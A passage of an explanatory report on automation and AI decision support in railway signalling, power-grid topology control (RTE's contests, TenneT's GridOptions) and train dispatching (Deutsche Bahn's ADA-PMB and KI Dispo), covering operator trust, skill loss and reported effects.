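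The questionnaire also measured how well signallers thought they understood ARS, which may differ from their actual understanding. Six of them disagreed that ARS always makes the same decision in the same circumstances, although it follows fixed rules. Signallers who spent more time on other things were more likely to assume that ARS was right when they were unsure. This could be well-founded confidence or early automation bias, and the study cannot distinguish between them.

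If understanding ARS does matter, training should help. In 2010 Balfe found that signallers had no standard training on it and learned about it from colleagues. Network Rail now has a 90-minute online course, *Introduction to Automatic Route Setting*, and the introduction of ARS at Three Bridges included simulator preparation and signaller training, according to Rail UK's *Better together… collaboration keeps the wheels turning… signalling success*. Experience seems to help too. Signallers in Edinburgh at first preferred to work without ARS, but came to prefer it after managers insisted that they leave it on. Engineers also improved its programming and timetable data during that time, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the change.

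### Routine performance and recovery from failure

Research in other fields suggests that automation that helps in normal running can make failures harder to handle. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, as automatic route setting does.

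Jamieson and Skraaning later challenged this finding in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested it. The dispute matters for railways because signallers, like nuclear operators, are experienced professionals, whereas much of the laboratory research used people new to the task.

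The signalling experiment supports the first half of the trade-off but cannot settle the second. The closed platform was a failure of the railway rather than of ARS, which kept working around it. The experiment did not include a sudden ARS shutdown or poor ARS decisions that signallers had to detect. Balfe and colleagues also did not report situation awareness, because there was no validated way to measure it in signallers.

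ARS failures are probably easier to handle than those in many experiments, because signallers intervene so often that they rarely lose touch with the traffic, and the interlocking still blocks conflicting routes. Rail Engineer, writing about failures on more automated railways, likewise describes the risk as mainly commercial, since wrong decisions would at worst bring trains to a standstill. But ARS introduces a new hazard because it keeps trains moving when the signaller does nothing, whereas on older equipment they would stop. A signaller who learns of an obstruction therefore has to act quickly to stop the software from sending a train towards it.

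ARS also makes recovery harder, even for skilled and attentive signallers, because it has allowed managers to give each of them a larger area. Each workstation in Balfe's interviews had replaced two to five older signal boxes. One signaller doubted that a single person could work such an area manually at peak times. The six signallers in the simulator managed it, with a workload of 5.6 out of 9, but they had almost no telephone calls to answer. A railway that relies on manual working as its fallback therefore needs enough staff to do it.

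### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's argument implies that signallers who seldom set routes will gradually lose the ability to do it well. None of the signalling studies described here measured this loss. In an exercise for Balfe's thesis, 22 human-factors specialists ranked the prevention of skill loss last among the principles of good automation. Balfe kept the principle because more reliable automation makes skill loss more likely.

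Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) provided more direct evidence in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, which tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to fly by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If signallers are similar, they will remember how to set a route but may become slower at working out the best order of trains, which is the skill they most need when ARS handles disruption badly.

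Simulator training is the most obvious remedy. Most centres with ARS already have simulators, which they use to train recruits and refresh experienced staff. Rehearsing disruption without ARS would probably preserve the relevant skills, but the signalling studies did not test this.

Some experimental evidence suggests that periods of manual working improve monitoring. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants took over an automated monitoring task for 10 minutes. Once the automation resumed, they detected more of its failures than people who had not had the manual period. This one experiment provides little evidence about the effect on skill over several years. Some signallers already switch ARS off at quiet weekends to relieve boredom, which gives them practice at setting routes but little at sorting out heavy traffic.

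Signallers can already adjust the automation by switching ARS off in one part of their area or taking a single train out of its control. The simulator results suggest that auto-routes could be a middle setting that keeps signallers more involved while adding modestly to their workload. It is unknown whether this would also preserve their skill, and finding out would require testing the same signallers over months or years.

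## AI that suggests how to switch the power grid: from competitions to TenneT's control room

Most AI tools for grid operators suggest actions that take effect only if an operator accepts them, whereas automatic route setting acts unless a signaller stops it. Researchers have concentrated on topology actions, which change the connections inside substations. Their programs first competed on simulated grids in contests that RTE, the French TSO, organised from 2019. TenneT, the Dutch TSO, has since put a tool called GridOptions into a control room, where it offers operators a choice of switching plans for the next day.

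### Why cheap actions are hard to find

Power lines, power stations and customers connect to metal conductors called busbars inside a substation. A switch called a busbar coupler joins two busbars. When the coupler is closed, the substation works as a single junction. Opening it splits the substation into two junctions and forces the power onto different paths.

Suppose two solar parks feed 90 and 70 megawatts into a substation, and lines A and B carry the power to the same city. Each line has a limit of 100 megawatts. Line A has half the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of line B, so it carries two-thirds of the power, about 107 megawatts, and is overloaded. Line B carries the other 53. An operator could open the coupler so that the first park feeds only line A and the second only line B. The lines would then carry 90 and 70 megawatts, both within the limit.

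This costs very little because nobody has to pay a generator. But if line A failed after the split, the first solar park would lose its only connection. Switching also wears the equipment and carries a small risk of error.

The right action is hard to find. Each line in a substation can usually connect to either of two busbars, so a substation with six connections allows 32 arrangements. Operators also have to carry out an optimal set of actions in full, because part of the set may not help at all, according to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a late 2025 survey by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO).

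In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 20,000 to 39,000 permitted arrangements of part of the Dutch grid for each hour of one day. A plan for the whole day uses one arrangement per hour, so there are about 10<sup>106</sup> possible plans.

### The competitions and their simulator

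RTE's contest series, Learning to Run a Power Network, asked participants to write programs, called agents, that could run a simulated grid without human help. The first contest lasted six weeks in 2019, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). Its grid had only 20 lines. By 2020 the organisers had moved to a grid with 59 lines, 37 points of consumption and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the design paper for a later edition.

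More than 300 people took part in the 2020 contest held with the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and the open-source simulator, Grid2Op.

| Element | Rule in the 2020 contest |
|---|---|
| Length of a run | One week in five-minute steps, 2,016 in all |
| State | The flow on every line, production and consumption at every point, and how long each line has been out |
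| Actions | More than 70,000 switching actions, plus changes to the output of power stations |
| Limits on actions | A waiting time before using the same equipment again, and several hours before reconnecting a lost line |
| Failure | Any loss of supply at a substation ends the run |
| Score | −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for also cutting operating costs |

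At each step the agent chooses an action or does nothing. Grid2Op checks the action against the rules, calculates the new flows and advances the simulation by five minutes. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects. Agents could simulate an action before choosing it, as an operator might, but they were given no advance information about faults or exact production and demand.

The contest had two tracks, each scored as an average over 24 test weeks. In the robustness track, an "opponent" program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, agents faced mixes of renewable and conventional generation that were not in their training data. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both, scoring 59.3 points in robustness against the runner-up's 46.9, and 51.1 in adaptability against 49.3. A conventional expert system that the organisers supplied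 for comparison scored about 25 in the robustness track.

Baidu's team reduced the possible actions to 1,000, then trained a neural network to choose among them, with survival time as the only reward. In the last days of the contest, the team added an evolutionary method, which varies the network's settings at random and keeps the versions that perform best. This raised the score by about 10 points.

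Machine learning helped more in the robustness track than in the adaptability track. The runner-up in the adaptability track used no machine learning. It simulated an ordered list of 200 switching actions and finished less than two points behind Baidu. A similar program came fifth in the robustness track, 18 points behind. Every leading agent that used reinforcement learning also simulated its best candidate actions before acting.

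The organisers described some of the winner's moves as seemingly superhuman, but the published rankings include no human operators. Every agent failed to complete the same nine of the 24 robustness weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand is high. The contest was deliberately severe, so these failures are weak evidence of how often an agent would fail on a real grid. In other ways the contest was too easy, because agents received complete and accurate data, which operators in Ohio did not have in 2003, and lost points only when customers lost supply. Real operators have to meet the N-1 criterion before anything fails.

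### Agents that had to warn the operator

The 2021 edition of the competition added a simulated operator with limited attention. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) argue that operators will stay in charge for the foreseeable future and that an imperfect agent is still useful if it signals when they should take over. Agents could therefore send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid when their proposed actions were unlikely to work.

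Constant alarms would be useless, so each one used up part of an attention budget, α. In the contest, the budget changed at every five-minute step *t* as follows:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\alpha_t-1 & \text{after an alarm}\\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t+1.5/288) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row but then had to wait about 16 hours before sending another.

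An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure. A later warning would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. For an alarm sent *m* minutes ahead, the score was

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{|35-m|}{25}\right)\times F$$

where *F* was 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. A warning 20 minutes ahead thus earned 40 points for the right area and 27 for the wrong one. An agent that avoided failure altogether received 100, and one that failed without a valid warning received −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

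The winner scored 57.5 overall and 51.9 for its alarms. The runner-up scored 47.6 and 31.2, and the fifth-placed agent had a negative alarm score. The top two agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Most of the failures without a valid warning came soon after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line, which left too little time for an alarm to count.

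The winning agent sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over all the test weeks, while there were eight failures. Some of the alarms that were not followed by a failure may have marked real dangers that the agent then overcame, but an operator would have had to investigate each of them. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

They also tested a simple alarm rule, which sent a warning whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when combined with an agent that took no action, but in only 10 when combined with an agent that searched for remedies. Simulating possible line losses in advance raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent's failures are harder to predict because it solves the easy problems and fails on the difficult ones. Bainbridge's argument about operators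 also applies here, since a better agent hands over harder situations.

No real operator took part in this contest, so it measured how well programs can time a warning but not whether a person who received one would understand the problem and find a remedy within 35 minutes.

### From autonomous agents to advisers

Some developers soon adapted their agents to suggest actions to operators. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, used a game-playing method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Their demonstration listed several switching actions with their likely effects in less than a second and left the choice to the operator. A 2023 version, in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, took less than three seconds. Trained agents are attractive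 mainly because they are fast, since most of the computing is done in advance.

AI tools that suggest how to switch the grid remain far from routine use. NESO found a handful of TSOs in "early, promising stages" of using machine learning to choose topologies. It lists three common weaknesses: the tools are fragile when the network changes, their decisions are hard to interpret, and they have difficulty balancing several aims. The first is a practical problem because maintenance changes a real grid all the time. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, found no paper by any of the 2021 winners, so later developers can learn about those agents mainly from recorded presentations.

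### How GridOptions builds a list of plans

GridOptions relies on search rather than a trained agent. The main account of the tool is *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024), whose first author, Jan Viebahn of TenneT, also co-wrote the analysis of the 2020 contest. The tool's first version covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Land there is fairly cheap, so developers want to connect many solar parks to lines with little spare capacity. Each evening, operators check the grid's security for the next day, and they can wait about an hour for the tool's results.

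The software first calculates the flow on every line for every permitted arrangement and every time step, both with all equipment working and after the loss of each single element. For speed, it uses a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that ignores losses and assumes normal voltage everywhere. It leaves out arrangements with more than three open couplers, and those in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

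Even after that, too many arrangements remain. A filter called Tetris selection first picks the one that stays within limits for the most consecutive hours. It then finds the hour with the fewest selected arrangements, adds the longest-lasting one that covers that hour, and repeats this step until every hour has enough choices. Operators prefer long-lasting arrangements because they require less switching.

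The remaining arrangements form a decision graph, a network of points and links. Each point stands for one arrangement at one time, and each link for the step to an arrangement at the next time. A path from the first hour to the last is a plan for the day. Every link has a cost, *C*, which is a weighted sum of costs such as line loading and the number of switching operations:

$$C=\sum_k w_k\,c_k$$

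Here *c<sub>k</sub>* is the cost on one objective and *w<sub>k</sub>* is its weight. For any set of weights, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the lowest total cost. GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random and keeps the best few plans for each. Putting most weight on switching produces a plan with few changes, while putting most weight on loading produces one with more spare capacity. The software also adds plans that keep one arrangement all day.

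This produces far more plans than an operator could read. GridOptions groups them by the substations they use and keeps the best in each group for each objective, which leaves about 20 to 30. Only these go through a full AC power flow calculation, which includes voltage and losses, in the same commercial program that TenneT uses for normal operations.

In the first deployment, the software only tested a fixed shortlist of switching plans against each day's new forecast. Searching for new plans every evening took too long, and operators would have had to understand a new set of unfamiliar plans each day. TenneT instead ran the search offline on past days, discussed the results with operators and then chose the shortlist. It expected to update the list about once a month.

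Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. On one day, switching two substations in the morning removed the predicted overloads in all but one time step. The plans also outperformed those that operators usually considered. These results are encouraging, but they come from the tool's developers, who left a systematic analysis of many congested days to a later article. They give no figures for how often operators adopted a plan or how much money the plans saved.

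### Four objectives and no single best plan

The 2024 account lists five objectives. Groeneveld and colleagues, who also worked with TenneT, reduce them to four that an operator would want to keep as low as possible:

- **Worst N-1 loading** is the highest loading that any line would reach in any hour after the loss of any single element, as a percentage of the line's limit.
- **Topological depth** is the largest number of extra busbars that open couplers create at any one time. More splits make the grid harder to understand.
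- **Number of switches** is the number of times during the day that the arrangement changes.
- **Hours away from the reference** is the time spent in any arrangement other than the reference topology, in which every coupler is closed.

Let *g<sub>t</sub>* be the arrangement in hour *t*, *L* its worst N-1 loading and *d* its depth. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The four objectives are then:

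$$\max_t L(g_t,t),\qquad \max_t d(g_t),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{23}[g_t\neq g_{t-1}],\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{23}[g_t\neq g_{\text{ref}}]$$

The invented plans below show why these aims conflict.

| Plan | Worst N-1 loading | Depth | Switches | Hours away from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep every coupler closed | 118% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: open one coupler from 16:00 to 22:00 | 103% | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C: open two couplers at 06:00 and leave them open | 94% | 2 | 1 | 18 |
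| D: change the arrangement five times | 82% | 3 | 5 | 24 |
| E: open two couplers at 04:00 and rearrange at noon | 97% | 2 | 2 | 20 |

An operator can discard plan E because C is at least as good on every objective and better on three. The other four plans form a Pareto front, which means that switching from one to another improves some objectives only by making others worse.

A single score would hide this conflict in its weights. Suppose the score is the loading plus a penalty for each switch, and the lowest total wins. With a penalty of one point, D wins with 87 to C's 95, but with a penalty of five, C wins with 99 to D's 107. The right penalty depends on the day. An operator who distrusts the solar forecast may want D's larger margin. If maintenance crews are working in the substations, C is easier to carry out. Plan B might be enough if a power station could cheaply reduce its output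 for a few hours.

### An exact search and its limits

GridOptions chooses its weights at random, so it may miss some worthwhile plans. With funding from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for critical networks, Groeneveld and colleagues developed a method that is guaranteed to find every worthwhile plan for their four objectives. It divides the day into blocks of consecutive hours in which the grid arrangement stays the same. A day with at most five switches can be divided in 44,552 ways, which a computer can check one by one.

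For each block and each permitted depth, the algorithm finds the arrangement that keeps the highest loading as low as possible. A plan's loading is that of its most heavily loaded block, so the algorithm can treat the blocks separately and then combine them. It also tries every useful way of returning to the reference topology. This produces the complete Pareto front within the chosen limits on depth and switching.

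The researchers tested the method on one heavily congested day in part of the Dutch grid. With every coupler closed, the worst N-1 loading exceeded 100% in almost every hour and peaked at 144%. Once the load flows were available, the algorithm took less than three minutes. It found 83 different combinations of values on the Pareto front, which more than 163 million plans could achieve. The lowest loading was about 80%, with five switches and a depth of 3. Some plans stayed below 100% with a single switch, and some with a depth of 2, but none of them used the reference topology at any point in the day.

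For comparison, the researchers built an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters good plans. They ran it with several settings and 15 random starting points, for up to 30 minutes each. The best version found 9 of the 83 combinations, and no version found a plan with a loading below 100%. An operator who relied on it might have paid power stations to change their output when a single switching step would have removed the calculated overloads. The search probably missed these plans because its random changes rarely produce a day's plan with few switches and no return to the reference.

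This does not mean that GridOptions misses the same plans, because the researchers did not compare the two. One of GridOptions' five original objectives limits how much equipment must change between successive arrangements. The exact method cannot handle this objective because the objective depends on pairs of arrangements, not on each block alone.

All these loadings come from a DC power flow. A result below 100% means that no line was overloaded in the calculation, but it does not show that voltages are acceptable, that the grid is stable or that protection equipment will work correctly. According to NESO, DC results typically differ from full AC results by 1–2%, but errors can reach about 25%. The high voltages that caused the Iberian blackout would not appear in a DC calculation. The algorithm also treats the forecast as certain. Its plans therefore still need a full AC study, which GridOptions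 performs on its shortlist, and separate stability checks.

### Would an operator switch it?

Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues took proposed topologies to experts at European TSOs and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the reasons for refusal into rules for the software (*Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, 2026).

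Some of these rules concern physics. A plan must not relieve one line by overloading another, and it must keep voltages within safe limits. It must also limit the difference in voltage angle (the timing of the alternating current) between two points, because a large difference can make it unsafe to close a switch between them. Other rules are practical, such as using few switching actions and coordinating with neighbouring grids. An optimiser that lacks these rules can propose plans that score very well on its own measures but that no operator would use. Interviews like these are a good way to find missing rules, although experts can only object to problems they notice in the examples they are shown.

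For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) studied how operators work during a shift, observing eight operators at TenneT for two half-shifts and speaking with four of them. The study is small and not fully independent, because Viebahn was Koster's mentor at the company. Operators were consulting GridOptions to compare its plans with their own judgement, but Koster describes the tool as still at an early stage.

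One incident during the study shows the limits of planning from forecasts. The load on one branch of the grid rose to 110% although the forecast had shown no congestion, and alarms sounded at 120%. The operator thought of two ways to reroute the power and simulated both, but neither was enough. Changing power station output would have taken too long. The operator therefore isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left that section without N-1 security, and then arranged for two producers to reduce their output. A plant that had declared no production turned out to be generating 70 megawatts.

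GridOptions would probably not have predicted this overload, because it uses data from the same forecasting software. Forecasts arrived only every one to three hours and did not show why a problem was likely, so operators spent much of their time comparing systems to find the cause. They felt they had to check the software's results because they were responsible for the decision.

Koster also reports that operators may temporarily accept an N-1 loading of 100–120%, depending on how much heat the equipment can tolerate. Overhead lines cool better than underground cables, so they allow slightly higher loading. In the invented example, an operator might therefore choose plan B, at 103%, even though software with a strict limit of 100% would have removed it from the list.

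### Several options instead of one recommendation

GridOptions leaves the choice of plan to the operator. It presents each plan's strengths and weaknesses as numbers, with no arguments for or against the plan. The main screen has a row for each plan with the highest loading in each hour, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The operator can open a plan to see the effect of each possible equipment failure and the position of every switch. The display also marks equipment that nobody can operate remotely.

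This design has clear advantages for planning a day ahead. Operators are responsible for judging how to balance security and simplicity, and they may have information that the software lacks, such as a change in maintenance work. Viebahn and colleagues add that operators are used to software that identifies problems and may not trust software that also offers solutions. Comparing plans helps them trust it. It may also reduce automation bias, because an operator has to examine at least two plans to choose between them but can accept a single recommendation with one click. The developers did not test this experimentally.

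More options also give operators more to review. The first deployment used a fixed shortlist partly for this reason, and nobody could review all 163 million plans on the exact Pareto front. Koster saw operators under pressure focus on a single chart of line loadings, and found that extra information about longer-term issues was counterproductive at such moments. A long list can also give a false sense of security, because the plans all rely on the same forecast. If the forecast omits a 70-megawatt plant, all 30 plans contain that mistake.

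The number of options should therefore depend on the time available. Operators can compare a range of plans the evening before, but with a few minutes left they probably need one or two, each with its main risk. Koster proposes letting operators steer the search, for example by limiting it to one region and five minutes of computing. GridOptions did not allow this when Koster studied it; operators could read its plans but not ask for a variation. Koster's mock-up would also track a chosen plan as new forecasts arrived, so operators could see when the plan was starting to fail.

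### Was GridOptions the first tool of its kind?

Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions "one of the first" AI-based decision support tools in a control room. NESO's survey supports that wording, but not a claim that GridOptions was the first. NESO interviewed six suppliers and nine TSOs and found topology optimisation tools partly developed and operational at 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States. Suppliers had offered live products for less than three years, so several companies were introducing such tools at about the same time. One tool in North America had saved 100 million dollars in congestion costs.

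The answer also depends on what counts as AI. NESO counted all automated topology optimisation, most of which involves no machine learning. GridOptions combines exhaustive calculation, random sampling and a shortest-path algorithm, so its 2024 version would not qualify if AI means only trained models. If search also counts, some of the other 13 TSOs may have had an equally good claim.

GridOptions stands out for giving its results directly to operators. At most of the organisations NESO studied, a support team ran the simulations and then advised the control room. NESO found that user interfaces were underdeveloped and that no tool was fully integrated with a TSO's other systems. It also found that, contrary to expectations, operators did not object to AI if it helped them in their work.

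NESO estimates that considering combinations of two or three switching actions could save Britain an extra 1–3% of its balancing costs, or up to about £75 million a year. University studies have suggested savings of up to 50%, but those plans involve more simultaneous actions than an operator could carry out. NESO proposes to have a first tool for overloaded lines by March 2028 and to release improved versions until 2036, as researchers learn to include voltage and stability.

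## Software and learning agents that reschedule trains

Train dispatchers usually start rescheduling only when a train is already late, and the other trains keep moving while they decide, whereas operators who use GridOptions can study switching plans the evening before. *Conflict-based search for real-time railway dispatching* (Luteberget, Ventura and Mannino, 2024) defines the problem as choosing a route and a schedule for each train, given the trains' current positions, so that no two trains use the same stretch of track at once and delays stay as small as possible. The schedule sets the order of the trains on each shared stretch and how fast each one runs. Luteberget and colleagues add that many traffic management systems still lack software that optimises these choices.

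### Whose train waits at a junction

Suppose a freight train reaches a junction at 10:03 and a late regional train at 10:04. Both need the single track beyond the junction. The freight train occupies that track for 8 minutes and the regional train for 3.

If the freight train goes first, the regional train waits until 10:11 and loses 7 minutes. If the regional train goes first, the freight train loses 9 minutes, 4 of them waiting until 10:07 and 5 braking and getting its heavy load moving again. Suppose also that regional passengers miss a connection if their train loses more than 5 minutes. The table gives the total for each order under four ways of counting these losses.

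| How the railway counts delay | Freight first | Regional first | Train that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute counts the same | 7 | 9 | Regional |
| Minutes on passenger trains count double | 14 | 9 | Freight |
| Every minute counts the same, and a missed connection adds 10 | 17 | 9 | Freight |
| Freight minutes count double, and a missed connection adds 10 | 17 | 18 | Regional |

Every row has the same trains and track, and only the weights differ. Whoever sets the weights has therefore largely decided, before the software runs, whose train waits.

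Written as mathematics, the software looks for the plan that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i w_i\,d_i+\sum_c v_c\,m_c$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the delay of train *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* its weight. For each connection *c*, *m<sub>c</sub>* is 1 if passengers miss it and 0 if they make it, and *v<sub>c</sub>* is the penalty. The plan must also keep trains apart. If trains A and B enter a shared stretch at times *t<sub>A</sub>* and *t<sub>B</sub>* and occupy it for *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* minutes, then

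$$t_B\ge t_A+p_A\quad\text{or}\quad t_A\ge t_B+p_B$$

The problem is hard because either train in each pair can go first. Thirty such pairs allow more than a billion combinations of orders, although good software can rule out most of them in large groups.

Comparing two trains can also mislead. Suppose the freight train, once it is 9 minutes late, misses its gap between two expresses further along and has to wait another 20 minutes. Letting the regional train go first would then delay the freight train by 29 minutes, so the freight train should go first even if passenger minutes count double.

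The first dispatching aid at Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, was limited because it resolved conflicts two trains at a time, using rules that operating experts had helped to write. Control centres tested it in 2011 and 2012. According to *Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB* (Richta, Rittner and Große, 2022), the aid was useful but never went into regular service. Its successor, ADA-PMB, considers all the trains in an area together.

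### How Deutsche Bahn's assistant finds a plan

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a program that belongs to DB InfraGO, the part of Deutsche Bahn that runs the tracks. The program takes a snapshot of the trains' positions, the timetable, closed tracks and the routes that the interlocking has already set. It then lists the possible routes and speed profiles for each train. In the paper's simple example, a single stretch between two main signals yields ten profiles, because a train may stop, slow down or run through.

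A commercial solver then searches for up to 60 seconds for the plan with the least delay at passenger and freight customers' stops, taking account of train priorities. It also calculates a bound, a level of delay that no plan could beat. If the best plan found has 100 weighted minutes of delay and the bound is 92, another plan could reduce the delay by at most 8%. ADA-PMB discards any result for which this figure is above 10%. Finally, the program compares the plan with the latest train positions, which may have changed during the calculation, and turns the plan into advice such as "let this train overtake" or "use another track".

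Machine learning only supports the solver. A model trained on earlier traffic situations predicts some of the speed profiles, and the solver uses these predictions to decide where to search first. It can abandon a bad prediction, so an error slows the search but does not make an unsafe or unfair plan acceptable. In slides from September 2025, Richta (2025) reports that this improves performance by up to about 10%. A second model, which predicted whether two trains should swap places, did not improve performance significantly.

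Researchers at TU Dresden have since given learning a larger role in a related task, changing trains' platforms and routes around a disrupted station. In *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming*, Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues (2026) use a learned model to discard some options before optimisation starts. Within 60 seconds, their method matched or improved on a recent rule-based method in more than 80% of real disrupted cases. It worked best when the program could restore discarded options during the search, since a learned model sometimes removes one that is needed.

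ADA-PMB does not check whether two journeys need the same vehicle or crew, partly because DB InfraGO lacks the data. It often plans only 20 minutes ahead, because too much changes over a longer period. It also cannot solve the whole network at once, so DB divides the network into areas and exchanges results between them. Neighbouring areas may need several runs before their plans agree.

### Equal treatment of train companies

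Competing companies, including other parts of Deutsche Bahn, run trains on DB InfraGO's network, and the law forbids DB InfraGO to favour any of them. Richta and colleagues give this as the reason for ruling out most machine learning at the core of the tool. If a freight company asks why its train waited, DB has to be able to explain the decision. An optimisation model has a written objective and written constraints, and Richta (2025) reports in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* that DB has disclosed them to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

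This argument is good but limited. Disclosure lets outsiders examine the weights but doesn't make the weights neutral, and the first table shows how much depends on them. The 10% tolerance also leaves some room for chance, because two plans can pass the test while making different companies' trains wait, and the solver may find either one first.

Train companies have their own dispatchers, who are responsible for the company's passengers, vehicles and crews, but not those of competitors. DB Regio, Deutsche Bahn's regional train company, gives its dispatchers a different assistant called KI Dispo, which uses reinforcement learning in a simulation. Richta lists it as in use in Stuttgart and Munich. According to Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB*, dispatchers can play a proposal forward like a video clip to see its effect on traffic before they decide.

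### Who has to approve the advice

Neither German assistant moves a train by itself. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024), a set of slides comparing the two, states that KI Dispo's users retain "full authority to act". ADA-PMB's advice usually passes through two people. The dispatcher reads it in a separate window, finds the trains on the main screen and, if the advice seems sensible, telephones the signaller. Zieger and Richta admit that this is too slow in the most stressful situations, when dispatchers don't use the advice. The assistant therefore helps least when dispatchers have the most conflicts to resolve, which resembles the "clumsy automation" that Balfe and colleagues suspected in automatic route setting.

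DB InfraGO plans to put advice from its scheduling assistant, ADA-PMB, directly on the main screen. The dispatcher and the signaller would each accept or reject it with a click, and would need to talk only if they disagreed. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* gives the end of 2027 as the target date. Fewer telephone calls would help, but staff also use those calls to share useful information. A signaller who knows that a train has a weak locomotive can mention it more easily in a conversation than with a "reject" button.

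On parts of the line between Munich and Lindau, no dispatcher monitors the traffic, and signallers began using ADA-PMB directly in 2025. It gives them help they didn't have before, but each signaller both judges the advice and carries it out, without a second opinion.

Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) has used its Rail Control System since 2009. International Railway Journal describes four parts: one compares actual traffic with planned traffic, one sends speed advice to drivers, one optimises the order of trains at bottlenecks and complicated station entrances, and one relays incident messages. If a driver reports a fault, for example, the dispatcher can delay the train's expected departure by five minutes. The system displays the resulting conflicts, and an optimiser compares possible solutions and selects the one with the least total delay. Belgium's Infrabel and DB's network company have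 also bought the system.

A dispatcher remains responsible for traffic in each Swiss sector. *Disposition im Bahnverkehr* (Kohli, 2015), a master's thesis on the usability of SBB's programs during disruption, describes the dispatcher as the person who decides what to do when trains deviate from the timetable. Drivers receive speed advice but still control their trains.

### Reported effects on punctuality

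The most detailed figures on ADA-PMB come from places around Frankfurt and Hanau where tracks merge. In Richta's slides, trains ran in the recommended order in 7,183 cases and did not in 3,048, so the order matched the advice about 70% of the time. Trains that ran as recommended did about 100 seconds better against the timetable on average. The effect varied widely between locations and was weak at Frankfurt's main station.

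These numbers are encouraging but don't establish that the advice saved 100 seconds. The count is based on what the trains did, not on whether a dispatcher read the advice, and an experienced dispatcher would often have chosen the same order anyway. Dispatchers may also have rejected advice mainly when something else was wrong, such as a faulty train, and those trains would probably have lost time in any order. A fairer test would show the advice during some randomly chosen periods and hide it during others. The same two figures appear in Deutsche Bahn's slides from March 2024, so they don't cover the newer pilots, including the one in which signallers use the tool alone.

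DB says KI Dispo avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in 2022 on the S-Bahn (suburban rail) networks of Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich, according to the trade site Pitane Blue (2023). That is about 160 minutes a day. Munich's central line alone carries around 900 trains a day, so the average saving across the three networks was less than 11 seconds per train. The benefit may still be worthwhile if it falls mostly on a few bad days. DB says dispatchers in Stuttgart can make up delays of up to eight minutes. Any figure for avoided delay is an estimate, because nobody can observe how late the same trains would have been without the tool.

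Dispatchers seem to have received ADA-PMB well, though the evidence comes from its developers. Berlin dispatchers, who helped to design the first pilot from 2020, gave mainly positive feedback. Users can also rate each piece of advice anonymously with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Passengers may not have noticed much improvement, as Bahnblogstelle (2026) reported in October 2026 that DB's long-distance trains were still unpunctual and that the head of DB InfraGO named 2029 as the turning point. ADA-PMB covers only four regions and cannot repair worn track, so poor punctuality nationwide is weak evidence against it.

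### The Flatland competition of 2020

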